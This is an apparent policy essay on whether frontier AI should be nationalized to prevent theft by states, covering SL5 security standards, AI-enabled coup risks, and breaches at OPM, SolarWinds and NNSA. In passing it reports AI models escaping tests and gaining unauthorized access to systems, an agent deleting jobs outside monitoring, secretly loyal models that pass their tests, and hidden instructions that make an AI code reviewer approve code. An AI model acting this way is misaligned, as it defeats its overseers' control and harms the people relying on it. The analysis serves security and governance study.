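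The hardest change would be commercial, because a lab's secret and its product are often the same file, whereas Boeing can build secret aircraft in one building and airliners in another. If the government classified the weights of a lab's best model, the lab could no longer run that model on regular servers for ordinary customers. It might keep its newest models on the classified side and sell older ones, which would protect the unreleased systems that The Cipher Brief identifies as the greatest concern. But it would lose income whenever a competitor released a better model. Mitch and colleagues note that companies can leave the program if they find the rules too burdensome and don't depend on government contracts. A lab with millions of paying customers could leave more easily than Lockheed could.

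Under the other model, the government owns the site and a contractor runs it. For example, the Energy Department owns Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers parts of nuclear weapons, and a subsidiary of Honeywell operates it. Nevo wants a similar arrangement for his full-scale data centers, with the state owning the buildings and a public-private partnership running them.

To use such a site, a lab would have to move its most valuable models there, let only vetted staff inside, and accept a landlord that could delay its work. Nevo does not say who would own the weights. At a weapons laboratory the government owns the designs and is the main customer, so copying that arrangement exactly would come close to nationalization. If the lab kept its weights and sold access to them, the government's role would be closer to providing a very secure building. This arrangement would do less to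 protect algorithmic secrets.

### Whether it would come too late

The main objection is that these measures would not bring the labs to SL5 in time. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people, the electricity industry adopted voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, and Congress made standards enforceable only in 2005, after an even larger blackout. That took forty years, and AI labs may not have that long. Ladish, citing RAND, said in 2024 that the research needed for SL5 might take up to five years, and he doubted that market incentives would be enough even with plenty of government encouragement. Federal standards bodies work slowly because they consult, and hurrying them risks locking in rules before anyone knows what works.

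The usual reply is that a government project would also start from nothing. Nevo writes that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a leading state's top-priority operations. A government project would therefore need the same new data centers and unfinished security hardware as private labs, and would also have to merge the companies.

This reply is convincing about construction and research, but less so about authority. The head of a government project could order researchers to stop work until a site was secure, while a regulator would first need a law, a standard and probably an inspection. Congress could narrow that gap by passing a law, before the new sites are ready, that lets the regulator halt training at labs that don't meet the standard. Meanwhile, work on the sites could begin before anyone decides who will use them, since Nevo intends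 his tools for either government agencies or companies.

Ladish favors a public-private partnership, but he concedes that centralization would make security much easier. He is unsure whether the partnership he wants would amount to partial nationalization. He also worries about a government monopoly on such a powerful technology and wants safeguards to keep the government accountable.

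## The case against concentrating frontier AI in the state

Some people share Ladish's worry about a government monopoly and think it is reason enough to oppose centralizing AI in the government. They think a government project might make it harder for China to steal powerful AI, but would also make it easier for a small group of Americans to use that AI to escape anyone's control. They consider the second danger worse because the United States would still have its own models after a theft and could build better ones, whereas a group that had seized power with AI could use the same AI to keep it.

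### What changes when only one project is left

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make the case most carefully in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They identify three ways that merging the West's frontier projects would concentrate power.

One argument against centralization is that it would leave no rival projects. OpenAI's researchers now know enough to spot something wrong with an Anthropic model, and have a commercial reason to point it out. After a merger, one organization would have all the chips and researchers, and few people outside it would have the expertise to notice misconduct or anything to gain by exposing it.

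Outsiders would also get worse access to advanced AI. A company with competitors has to sell its best models, or its customers will buy from someone else. A single project could keep its newest model for itself and its sponsors, and leave businesses, newspapers and opposition parties with weaker ones. Hadshar and Davidson expect advanced AI to make people far more able to shape their lives, so they think people without it would lose a good deal of power.

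Finally, the project and the executive would merge. Hadshar and Davidson point out that the president can work much more closely with one lab than with five. The project would gain government resources that have nothing to do with AI, and neither side would be independent enough to restrain the other.

A private monopoly would also eliminate rivals and reduce access, so those two problems come from centralization rather than nationalization. But keeping several labs would not preserve competition if the state owned them all, because their directors would answer to the same president. Competition does not guarantee access either. OpenAI had many rivals in June 2026, when it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

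### Why written checks are weaker than competition

The law that set up a single project could try to replace the checks lost in the merger. It could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, require the project to publish its risk analyses, and forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson think such checks would help but would be easier to reverse than competition, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival." A lab that hoards its best model loses money to its rivals even without official oversight, but a rule against hoarding would have to be enforced against a project that was growing more powerful. Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a design that explains what would stop such a project from eventually ignoring its rules.

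Competition also depends on government policy. The government's June export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models, and a future government could ban competing labs outright. But it would have to do so publicly, and companies with lawyers and shareholders would oppose it, whereas a centralized project could quietly stop following an internal rule.

Hadshar and Davidson call their work a rough research note and say that centralization is "probably net bad", though its overall effect is very unclear. They think the government could secure several labs, but add that they are not security experts. They also acknowledge that regulation might fail to stop private labs from racing each other, and that somebody might design a single project whose checks would hold. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control below 10 percent, and accept that someone more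 worried about it might favor one project. They think how well an arrangement is designed matters more than whether it has one project or several.

### State capture and AI-enabled coups

State capture can happen in two directions. A faction in government, such as a president's inner circle or a group of officers, can take control of the AI project and use it for its own ends. The project's leaders or contractors can also take control of the government. The arms industry provides a mild example of the second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that defense contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in politically important districts.

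The most extreme risk is a coup. Coups have always needed soldiers to follow the plotters' orders and officials to keep the country running, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could do the work of these soldiers and officials.

A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally rather than the law. This would look like modernization at first. Once the systems did enough of the work, he could order them to do something that people would have refused to do, such as keeping him in power after he lost an election.

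The project's leader could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model would pass its tests and behave normally while helping to build its successors, and would give them the same loyalty. The military would eventually install one of these successors, which would later act for the leader.

If either group alone had access to the strongest AI for a time, it could also use that AI to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and break into computers until the group was strong enough to take over.

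A single project makes several of these steps easier. Hadshar and Davidson think that it could more easily keep its best systems to itself, and that a secret loyalty in an AI system would be harder to find with fewer independent experts looking for it. One remedy in *AI-Enabled Coups* is for governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which is impossible if there is only one.

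The coup argument is about future systems, since nobody has built AI that can replace an army. So is Aschenbrenner's argument, because he expects theft to be disastrous only if AI becomes powerful enough to decide wars. It would be inconsistent to assume superintelligence when assessing the risk of Chinese espionage but not when assessing the risk of a coup by the White House.

### The record of state control over communications

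Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, expects politicians with power over AI companies to use that power for political purposes, as they have with other communications technologies. His argument rests on this history and doesn't require superintelligence.

Thierer's evidence on speech comes from broadcasting, where the government controls the airwaves and licenses stations. He says that Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and over comedians' jokes about Trump. An official with similar power over AI companies could pressure them over their models' answers about a war or an election. Thierer adds that the Trump administration has used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open.

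Thierer also argues that regulators come to protect the companies they oversee. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public's interest with that of the existing firms. President Carter later appointed him to head the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the airlines had captured the board so completely that the only remedy was to abolish it, and he helped do so. A government that depended on one AI project for its defense would have an even stronger reason to shield that project from criticism and competition.

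These examples show that officials can abuse regulatory powers over private companies, which is a narrower conclusion than Thierer draws. The Civil Aeronautics Board never owned an airline, and the Federal Communications Commission doesn't own the stations it licenses. Plans to secure private labs through mandates carry the same risk, since a security regulator that can halt a training run could threaten to do so for political reasons. Thierer would accept generally applicable rules, which are harder to aim at one company, but he does not discuss how private labs would keep foreign spies out.

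### Aschenbrenner's reply

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner answers that private control is more dangerous than state control. If superintelligence can overthrow a government, he argues, private development will give a chief executive the means to do it. The executive would not need the staff's cooperation, since AI would have replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner also thinks labs' internal controls are so poor that an ordinary, unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed.

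He argues that democracies already know how to live with governments that have overwhelming force. The US military could seize power tomorrow, but the Constitution, the courts, and a professional culture in which generals refuse illegal orders hold it back, and these checks have lasted for centuries. By contrast, he says, the special governance arrangements of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested," presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days. He adds that the country does not keep the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving private companies their own arsenals.

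Aschenbrenner wants to avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which was hidden from most of Congress and even from the vice president. He suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. He also expects companies to develop civilian AI freely after the emergency, much as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner. But he doesn't say who would declare the emergency over, and a government that benefited from it might never do so.

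His comparison with corporate boards is persuasive. A handful of directors who can lose a fight with their own chief executive in under a week should not be the main protection against a coup. But automation would weaken the checks on government too. A general's refusal matters because the order needs soldiers to carry it out. If AI can replace lab employees who might resist their chief executive, it can also replace soldiers who might refuse a president's orders.

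The comparison also leaves out external checks on private labs. An executive who tried to seize power would have to overcome the government and probably several other labs with similar models. A president in command of the only project would face fewer obstacles. Aschenbrenner could answer that neither the government nor the other labs could resist a company that was far enough ahead. Hadshar and Davidson take this possibility seriously and suggest making the leading lab offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell other labs the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods). These measures would limit its lead, but the sales would also put valuable weights on more companies' servers, where spies could steal them.

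### What each side has to show

Supporters of a government project have to show that courts, Congress and the military could still restrain a president who no longer needed many people's cooperation. They also have to show that the project would prevent many more thefts than well-defended private labs would. Opponents have to show that the government can secure several labs, and that no lab would get so far ahead that the others could no longer check it.

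Even if the two sides agreed on the probabilities, they could disagree about which outcome is worse. Suppose a project cut the chance of a decisive theft by 30 percentage points and raised the chance of a permanent seizure of power by 2 points. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. The project would do more harm than good in expectation if the seizure of power were more than 15 times as harmful as the theft. Aschenbrenner would reject a ratio that high, because he thinks a theft could let the Chinese Communist Party dominate the world, which would also be a dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson would probably dispute the 30-point reduction, because they think China would respond to a merger by working faster and trying harder to steal.

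### Shared ownership

Bostrom proposes "open global investment" to avoid both a state monopoly and a closely held private one. One or more AI companies would sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rival governments, while the host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. He considers the present arrangement a rough approximation of this model, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought it a little closer.

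He prefers this to nationalization for several reasons. The company and the government could each block the other, and property law is older and better tested than any institution the government could invent for AI. Investors in many countries, including powerful people in the United States, would lose money if the government seized the company, so they would have reason to defend its independence. Foreign governments with shares might be somewhat less desperate to race or sabotage the American effort.

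Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer, because an American government project would exclude the 95.8 percent of the world's population who aren't American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates about 0.96 for the government project, even if every American had an equal stake in it, and 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership.

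The Gini coefficient is a poor guide to the danger of a coup because it shows little about how much the people at the top control. If Americans had equal stakes in a government project, the top 1 percent of the world's people would hold about 24 percent of it. The richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger share of its stocks. Bostrom would reply, fairly, that a real government project would be far from equal. But his own example includes special shares with 1,000 votes each, which might go to founders, so a company could spread its profits widely and still leave control with a few people.

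Parts of his model also conflict with security. To discourage the government from seizing the company, he suggests putting data centers and even model weights abroad, as far as security allows. Foreign governments might also hold cryptographic keys, and American data centers would shut down unless enough of those governments kept sending approval. Storing the weights at more sites would create more places to steal them from, and an attacker who gained control of the shutdown system could use it for sabotage.

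Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. With only one, the government might suppress the company's competitors and then supervise it very closely, which would bring back most of what worries Hadshar and Davidson. Having several companies is much better for preventing a concentration of power.

### An allied consortium and a limited project

Another way to restrain a government is to give other governments a share of control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. He ranks it against a private and a national project on seven criteria, four of which matter most here (1 is best):

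| | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Not prone to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's judgments, and they don't show how large the gaps are. He thinks a national project would be the hardest to steal from but also the most open to misuse. He rates an allied project fairly well on both counts but considers it the least likely to happen. His model for the allied project is the F-35 fighter program, which is not a very reassuring precedent for security because spies stole plans for the aircraft from its contractors. Bostrom also warns that even an international project limited to allies could find it very hard to keep its secrets.

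Aschenbrenner also wants allies involved, partly as a check on how the United States uses superintelligence. He cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their atomic work and not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. The agreement's later history supports Hadshar and Davidson's doubts about written checks. In 1946 Congress cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent. Britain had little leverage to enforce the agreement because the United States had the bombs and the factories.

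Allies would have a stronger veto if it were built into the hardware. Belfield describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. This could stop one government from secretly training a new model, but not from misusing a model the partners had already trained.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a more modest safeguard, in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Of these designs, this one does the most to address both worries, because the most valuable weights would stay in one guarded place while competing companies gave the public access to slightly weaker models. But it would still depend on the project obeying a written rule to share.

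Leicht wrote *Locked Down* after an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He expects the state to take much more control of frontier AI, whether or not anyone finds a satisfactory design for that control. He thinks it could last, because a state with the best AI could use it to monitor chips and watch anyone trying to catch up. He therefore wants to divide the new powers between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside organizations. This would not require the labs to merge. The Super Intelligence Force, which the president created and the intelligence director chairs, moves in the opposite direction.

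## What state-proof security requires and which parts need a government

Hadshar and Davidson's position depends on the government being able to secure several private labs. The expert Aschenbrenner quotes thought that getting the risk of theft down to single digits would more or less require a government project. RAND's 2024 report listed benchmark measures for SL5. By the end of 2026, engineers had drafted specifications for much of SL5, so it is possible to check which requirements a company could meet alone.

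### How far the labs are from SL5

Labs don't publish their security levels. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of an industry effort to reach SL5, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind.

Anthropic's own account is consistent with her estimate. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those attackers. The admission about itself is credible because it is embarrassing, but the claim about competitors is weaker evidence because Anthropic can't inspect their systems.

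Anthropic expects to need a standard that would protect against theft by states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration," according to its policy as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A later version of the policy names SL4, one level below SL5, in its recommendations for the whole industry, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

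The company has adopted some measures that SL5 would require, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and lists of permitted software. But it redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls in its August report, so outsiders can't tell how well those controls work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled thief would try to avoid detection.

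Several incidents in 2026 showed that labs can fail to isolate a system they believe is isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment run by another company. Nobody is known to have stolen weights this way, and a test environment differs from a server that stores weights. But an air gap also depends on people configuring it correctly, including people at suppliers.

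In another, arguably more worrying incident, an AI agent working on one of Anthropic's sensitive computing clusters, outside the company's automated monitoring, deleted a large number of jobs. As rud.is points out, Anthropic noticed only because of the damage. An agent that had quietly copied something might have gone unnoticed.

### What the SL5 Standard requires

The most detailed specification is version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. The task force is a nonprofit effort founded a year earlier, and its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The task force planned for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, and expertise years ahead of anything public.

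This first version covers only measures that labs must start years in advance, such as buildings, chips and vetting programs. The task force wants labs to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It is most concerned about a lab close to fully automating AI research, and OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, such automation will probably arrive before SL5 unless labs change course.

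The most familiar part of state-proof security is the facilities. Any computer with network access to protected models or secrets must be in a "Red Zone", a sealed area built to the applicable government rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Red Zones have soundproof walls, radio shielding, no wireless devices and normally no windows. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind them. Racks that process the weights need extra shielding to cut electromagnetic leakage by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, because spies can extract information from stray signals.

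A company can pay for all of this, but it can't accredit itself with the government's authority. The draft therefore makes the company's security chief responsible for certification. The task force calls it an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The Defense Department's experience with self-certifying contractors suggests that outside inspectors are needed.

The hardware requirements are harder to meet. A chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so a thief who controls the host computer or opens the chip may be able to read them. The standard calls for chips that block the host from their memory, encrypt the data they send each other, run only approved code and resist tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer some of this, but they rely on the host's processor to help enforce the isolation, and commercial security designs don't cover physical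 attacks. Chipmakers have to include these features before they finalize a design, so a lab can't add them in an emergency.

To secure their supply chains, labs also have to test and X-ray components, look for counterfeits, and use several suppliers where they can. The government can get chips from vetted manufacturers through its Trusted Foundry program, which is open only to the government and its contractors. It can also restrict what everyone buys. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage the use of Chinese components.

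Training data is part of the supply chain too, because an attacker can plant text that makes a model misbehave later. The task force would quarantine all outside data until it passes screening, but acknowledges that nobody can reliably detect such attacks by a sophisticated adversary. A government project would have the same problem.

The network has no outside connections. The weights stay inside it in "weight enclaves", each confined to one building and running only code that staff have tested and signed. Hardware caps how fast data can leave. This cap protects the weights even if nobody notices an attempted theft, provided the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it.

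To make the theft of a two-terabyte model take a year, for example, a lab would have to cap outgoing data at about 63 kilobytes per second. At four bytes per token, that is about 16,000 tokens per second, enough for some 320 conversations at 50 tokens per second each. A research team could manage with this, but a lab running thousands of AI agents would have to ration their output. The task force suggests measures such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave.

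The cap also makes it difficult to train one model across several sites. Enclaves in different buildings can't connect directly, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Ordinary network traffic between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. Government contractors can use NSA-certified devices that meet a higher standard than those the draft requires.

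The task force is least sure that a private company can do enough on vetting. The task force sorts staff into five tiers, with a disclosure form modeled on the one for security clearances. Only people in the top tier could enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two of them would have to be there at all times. But companies can search only records they can lawfully obtain, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely they monitor employees. The task force says labs may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal authority to vet people well enough.

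The draft therefore supports Aschenbrenner's view that labs need government help, but it doesn't show that they need government ownership. Labs can buy the buildings and networks, though these are expensive, and a government project would depend on the same chip manufacturers. The clearest gap in what labs can do alone is vetting. The draft is also a first version that nobody has tested against a real attacker, so even a lab that followed it completely might fall short of SL5.

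### Running a finished model

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, sets out a way to reach SL5 for a narrower task. RAND proposes buildings designed solely for inference, with three main protections:

1. **Partitioning.** Designers divide the system into separate areas, each with a limited job. Someone who breaks into the area that receives questions does not thereby reach the weights.
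2. **One-way data links.** A data diode is hardware that lets information travel in only one direction, such as an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An attacker who sends commands through an incoming diode gets no reply through it, which makes it hard to explore the system. Answers still have to leave by another route, so the design also has to control what goes out.
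3. **Formal verification.** Engineers mathematically prove that a circuit or program meets its written specification. RAND would use this for the rules that govern exchanges between areas. The proof can't show that the specification anticipated every attack, and it becomes much harder as a system grows, so RAND strips out every feature the building doesn't need.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation from five months earlier, helps explain the approach. Comer and Young (2026) chose fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what comes in, and accepted that the data center would work intermittently and with delays. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside."

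RAND says these centers can be built today with proven technologies. It also recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so its claim seems to be that the components exist. The July 2026 research agenda *AI Security Priorities* calls protecting weights from the strongest adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. Both claims can be true if RAND's solution works only for a restricted service.

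Serving a model is easier to secure than research because the weights are finished, the software can stay fixed, and the answers are usually small. Researchers write new code every day and sometimes need to examine a model's internals, and training involves heavy traffic among thousands of chips. The SL5 Standard bans interactive programming inside weight enclaves, which is a minor restriction on serving but a serious one on research.

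RAND's design would therefore leave two large gaps. It protects a model only after the model arrives, so a thief could steal the weights earlier, from wherever the model was trained. It also can't host an ordinary chatbot. Nevo told AI Frontiers (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025) that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody could extract its weights through the connection. An attacker can also collect a model's answers and train an imitation on them. RAND recommends its centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Most early customers would presumably be public agencies, but private companies could own and run the buildings.

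### Protecting algorithmic secrets

Limiting outgoing data does little to protect a method that a researcher can explain in conversation. Another RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., July 2026), defines five separate levels for protecting such secrets. These levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are meant to stop the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5.

These secrets are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were a year behind would need almost three times as much computing power to match the leader.

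Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal methods. Six of these, such as looking over someone's shoulder or drawing a researcher into revealing too much, have no close equivalent in RAND's earlier list of ways to steal weights. The experts they consulted worried most about human intelligence, meaning spying through people.

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and ISL3 resembles what security-conscious defense contractors already do. The top two levels would change how researchers live as well as how they work. At ISL4, employees handle sensitive methods in shielded, soundproof rooms, report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and are checked when they leave. They must also take vacations, partly so that colleagues covering for them can notice anything odd. At ISL5, nobody can work remotely, the most sensitive compartments share no staff,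 and researchers might live on site.

These demands are severe because researchers know the secrets themselves. Isolated sites prevent outsiders from overhearing conversations or photographing screens. Vetting matters because a researcher who knows the method can leak it without breaking into anything. Travel restrictions keep employees away from places where a foreign intelligence service could more easily approach or pressure them, or search their devices.

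These levels are based on expert opinion. RAND drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 20 participants, half of whom contributed remotely. Only one participant is listed as having expertise in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how spies operate than how the restrictions would affect a lab. Most people with an intelligence background considered physical protections such as shielded rooms essential against states, while some traditional cybersecurity experts doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

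Nevo, a co-author of the report, has said that SL5 would not require putting a whole lab in a SCIF, because most staff don't need direct access to the best model's weights. That is reasonable for weights, but many more people need to know the methods, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting methods to conflict more with productivity.

A lab could aim to protect its weights at SL5 and its methods at a lower level, which RAND explicitly allows. This is probably the most plausible version of a state-proof private lab, but it would not satisfy Aschenbrenner, who thinks protecting the methods is more urgent.

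### What only the state can provide

Companies lack five powers that matter for SL5. For each, the question is whether the government could use it on behalf of a private lab.

| Power | What a company can do alone | How the state could lend the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory vetting | Make background checks a condition of employment | Search government records under a contract or a new law |
| Criminal penalties | Fire or sue a thief | Prosecute under existing law, or pass stricter laws |
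| Counterintelligence | Monitor its own staff and systems | Investigate foreign spies and warn the lab |
| Armed protection | Hire armed guards | Have police or soldiers ready to respond |
| Classified threat knowledge | Buy commercial intelligence | Brief cleared staff, or share warnings with the source removed |

None of these requires the government to own the lab. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is already a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. Congress could go further, as it did with the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons design even if a private person works it out without government help. A similar law for AI would give the state extensive control over what labs could publish or sell, without changing who owns them.

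Private companies own many nuclear power plants and employ armed guards to protect them, but federal rules don't require the operators to defend against attacks by enemy states, which remains the government's job. A frontier lab could divide the work the same way, with its own guards handling intruders and the military handling anything like a commando raid.

Counterintelligence is the hardest government power to share with a lab. The FBI can get a court order to wiretap a suspected spy, and intelligence agencies can watch the foreign service that recruited him. A lab can't legally do either. The agencies can pass on what they learn, but they choose which targets to pursue. In a dispute with the government like Anthropic's in 2026, officials could also put pressure on a lab that depends on them by withholding help.

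Government control matters more when a lab refuses the help. Officials running a government project could require everyone to work at an isolated site and accept travel limits, while a private lab's executives might decide that they would lose too many researchers under ISL5. A law could impose the same conditions on private labs. In either case, civilian researchers could resign.

### Models that find software flaws

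AI models have themselves become tools for breaking into computer systems. In May 2025, Thiergart cited a recent case of someone using OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. A year later, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 such a large advance in hacking ability that it restricted access to the model and started a program to help secure critical software.

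These models help attackers at every stage of a break-in. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* warns that adversaries can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* adds that smaller states and non-state groups may become capable of attacks that once took highly skilled teams. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers a lab can stop, so a lab's level can fall even if its defenses haven't changed. A lab that could resist criminal gangs in 2024 may no longer be able to if the gangs have better tools.

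Defenders also have some advantages. A frontier lab can use its newest model to find and fix flaws in its own source code before anyone outside has access to the model. It can also rehearse part of a state's attack without waiting for government hackers, which slightly weakens Ladish's argument that labs need them. The benefit is probably greatest for small systems that rarely change, like RAND's inference centers, where engineers might check all the important code. In a research network, daily changes would keep introducing new flaws.

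Anthropic expects attackers to gain the advantage, since models are improving faster than defenses. A successful theft could also make the next one easier, because the thief could use the stolen model to attack other labs.

Using AI for defense creates another route for attackers. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* (2026) warns that someone who can feed input to a model can deliberately make it misbehave, and that nobody knows how to eliminate this risk. An attacker might hide instructions in code so that the lab's AI reviewer approves it. The SL5 Task Force treats compromised or disloyal models as a kind of insider, but version 0.1 of its standard has no measures specifically for disloyal ones.

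## The breach records of government agencies and technology firms

Aschenbrenner's fourth premise is that only a government has the authority and know-how to withstand a top-priority theft attempt. Foreign states have been breaking into American agencies, technology companies and defense contractors for two decades. The best-documented cases offer some evidence about whether government or business keeps secrets better, but they are more useful for judging particular security practices, because both have examples of good and bad practice.

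### Federal agencies

In 2014, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel department, held the background files of people who had applied for security clearances. Krebs on Security (2016) recounts how OPM was breached, drawing on a House investigation. On March 20, 2014, the government's computer emergency team warned OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM watched the intruder for two months to learn what it could, then expelled it on May 27. But OPM missed a second intruder, who had logged in on May 7 with the credentials of a contractor that carried out background investigations.

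The second intruder copied the clearance files in July and August 2014, 4.2 million personnel records in December, and fingerprints the following March. OPM found the first sign of the intrusion on April 15, 2015, more than eleven months after it began. By then the intruder had background files on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them. According to FedScoop, lawmakers concluded that a contract engineer at OPM had made the discovery, though a software vendor was originally credited with it.

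The House Oversight and Government Reform Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) could have prevented the theft and that its leaders had failed to act on repeated recommendations from the agency's inspector general. Federal rules had long required a second proof of identity for remote logins, but OPM did not introduce it until early 2015. The committee thought earlier adoption would have kept the second intruder out.

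An intelligence source asked Krebs on Security whether hackers who could copy clearance records might also have changed them to clear someone they had already recruited. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. But vetting is the clearest benefit the state can offer a private lab, and a foreign intelligence service had access to the vetting files for most of a year.

In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into nine federal agencies through Orion, software from the Texas company SolarWinds that the agencies used to monitor their networks. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by Congress's audit office, GAO, the Russians had access to the company's network as early as January 2019. They hid a backdoor in an Orion update that customers could download from late March to early June 2020. Once installed, the backdoor stayed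 inactive for about two weeks, then sent out information about the victim's systems, which the Russians used to decide which victims to pursue. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received the update, but SolarWinds estimated that the Russians went on to break into fewer than 100.

The intruders had access for several months before FireEye, a private security firm that was also a victim, discovered the campaign in November. The purpose was espionage, and the government has not published a full list of what the agencies lost. A year later, GAO was still warning that the Russians might have undetected access.

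The Treasury also learned of its 2024 intrusion from a company, BeyondTrust, which supplied its remote technical support software. On December 8, BeyondTrust reported that someone had stolen a key protecting the service. The Department of the Treasury (2024) told the Senate in a notice that a group backed by the Chinese state had stolen the key and used it to reach some employees' workstations and unclassified documents. The department did not say in that notice how long the group had had access.

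In July 2025, hackers used a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-management software, to get into the National Nuclear Security Administration, which designs and maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft traced the exploitation of SharePoint flaws to three Chinese groups, beginning as early as July 7, according to Salem's *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (2025). Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025) reported that the Energy Department, the agency's parent, confirmed the breach and said it began on July 18. The news was public by July 23, so the breach was detected within days.

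Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cited an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter, who said that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been lost. This is only modestly reassuring, since investigators know little in the first week. Harris and Harris thought the Energy Department was the most likely home for a national AI project, so its security record matters more here than OPM's.

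### Technology companies

Google detected Chinese hackers in its network in December 2009 and announced the break-in a month later, without saying how long they had been inside. The hackers had stolen intellectual property and accessed targeted Gmail accounts. The break-in was part of a campaign against more than two dozen companies, which became known as Operation Aurora.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest official account of what Google did next. The board was a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major hacking incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. The review describes a group that wanted the source code of companies' login systems, the names of the engineers who wrote it, and where companies kept their cryptographic keys. With these, the hackers could log in as legitimate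 users.

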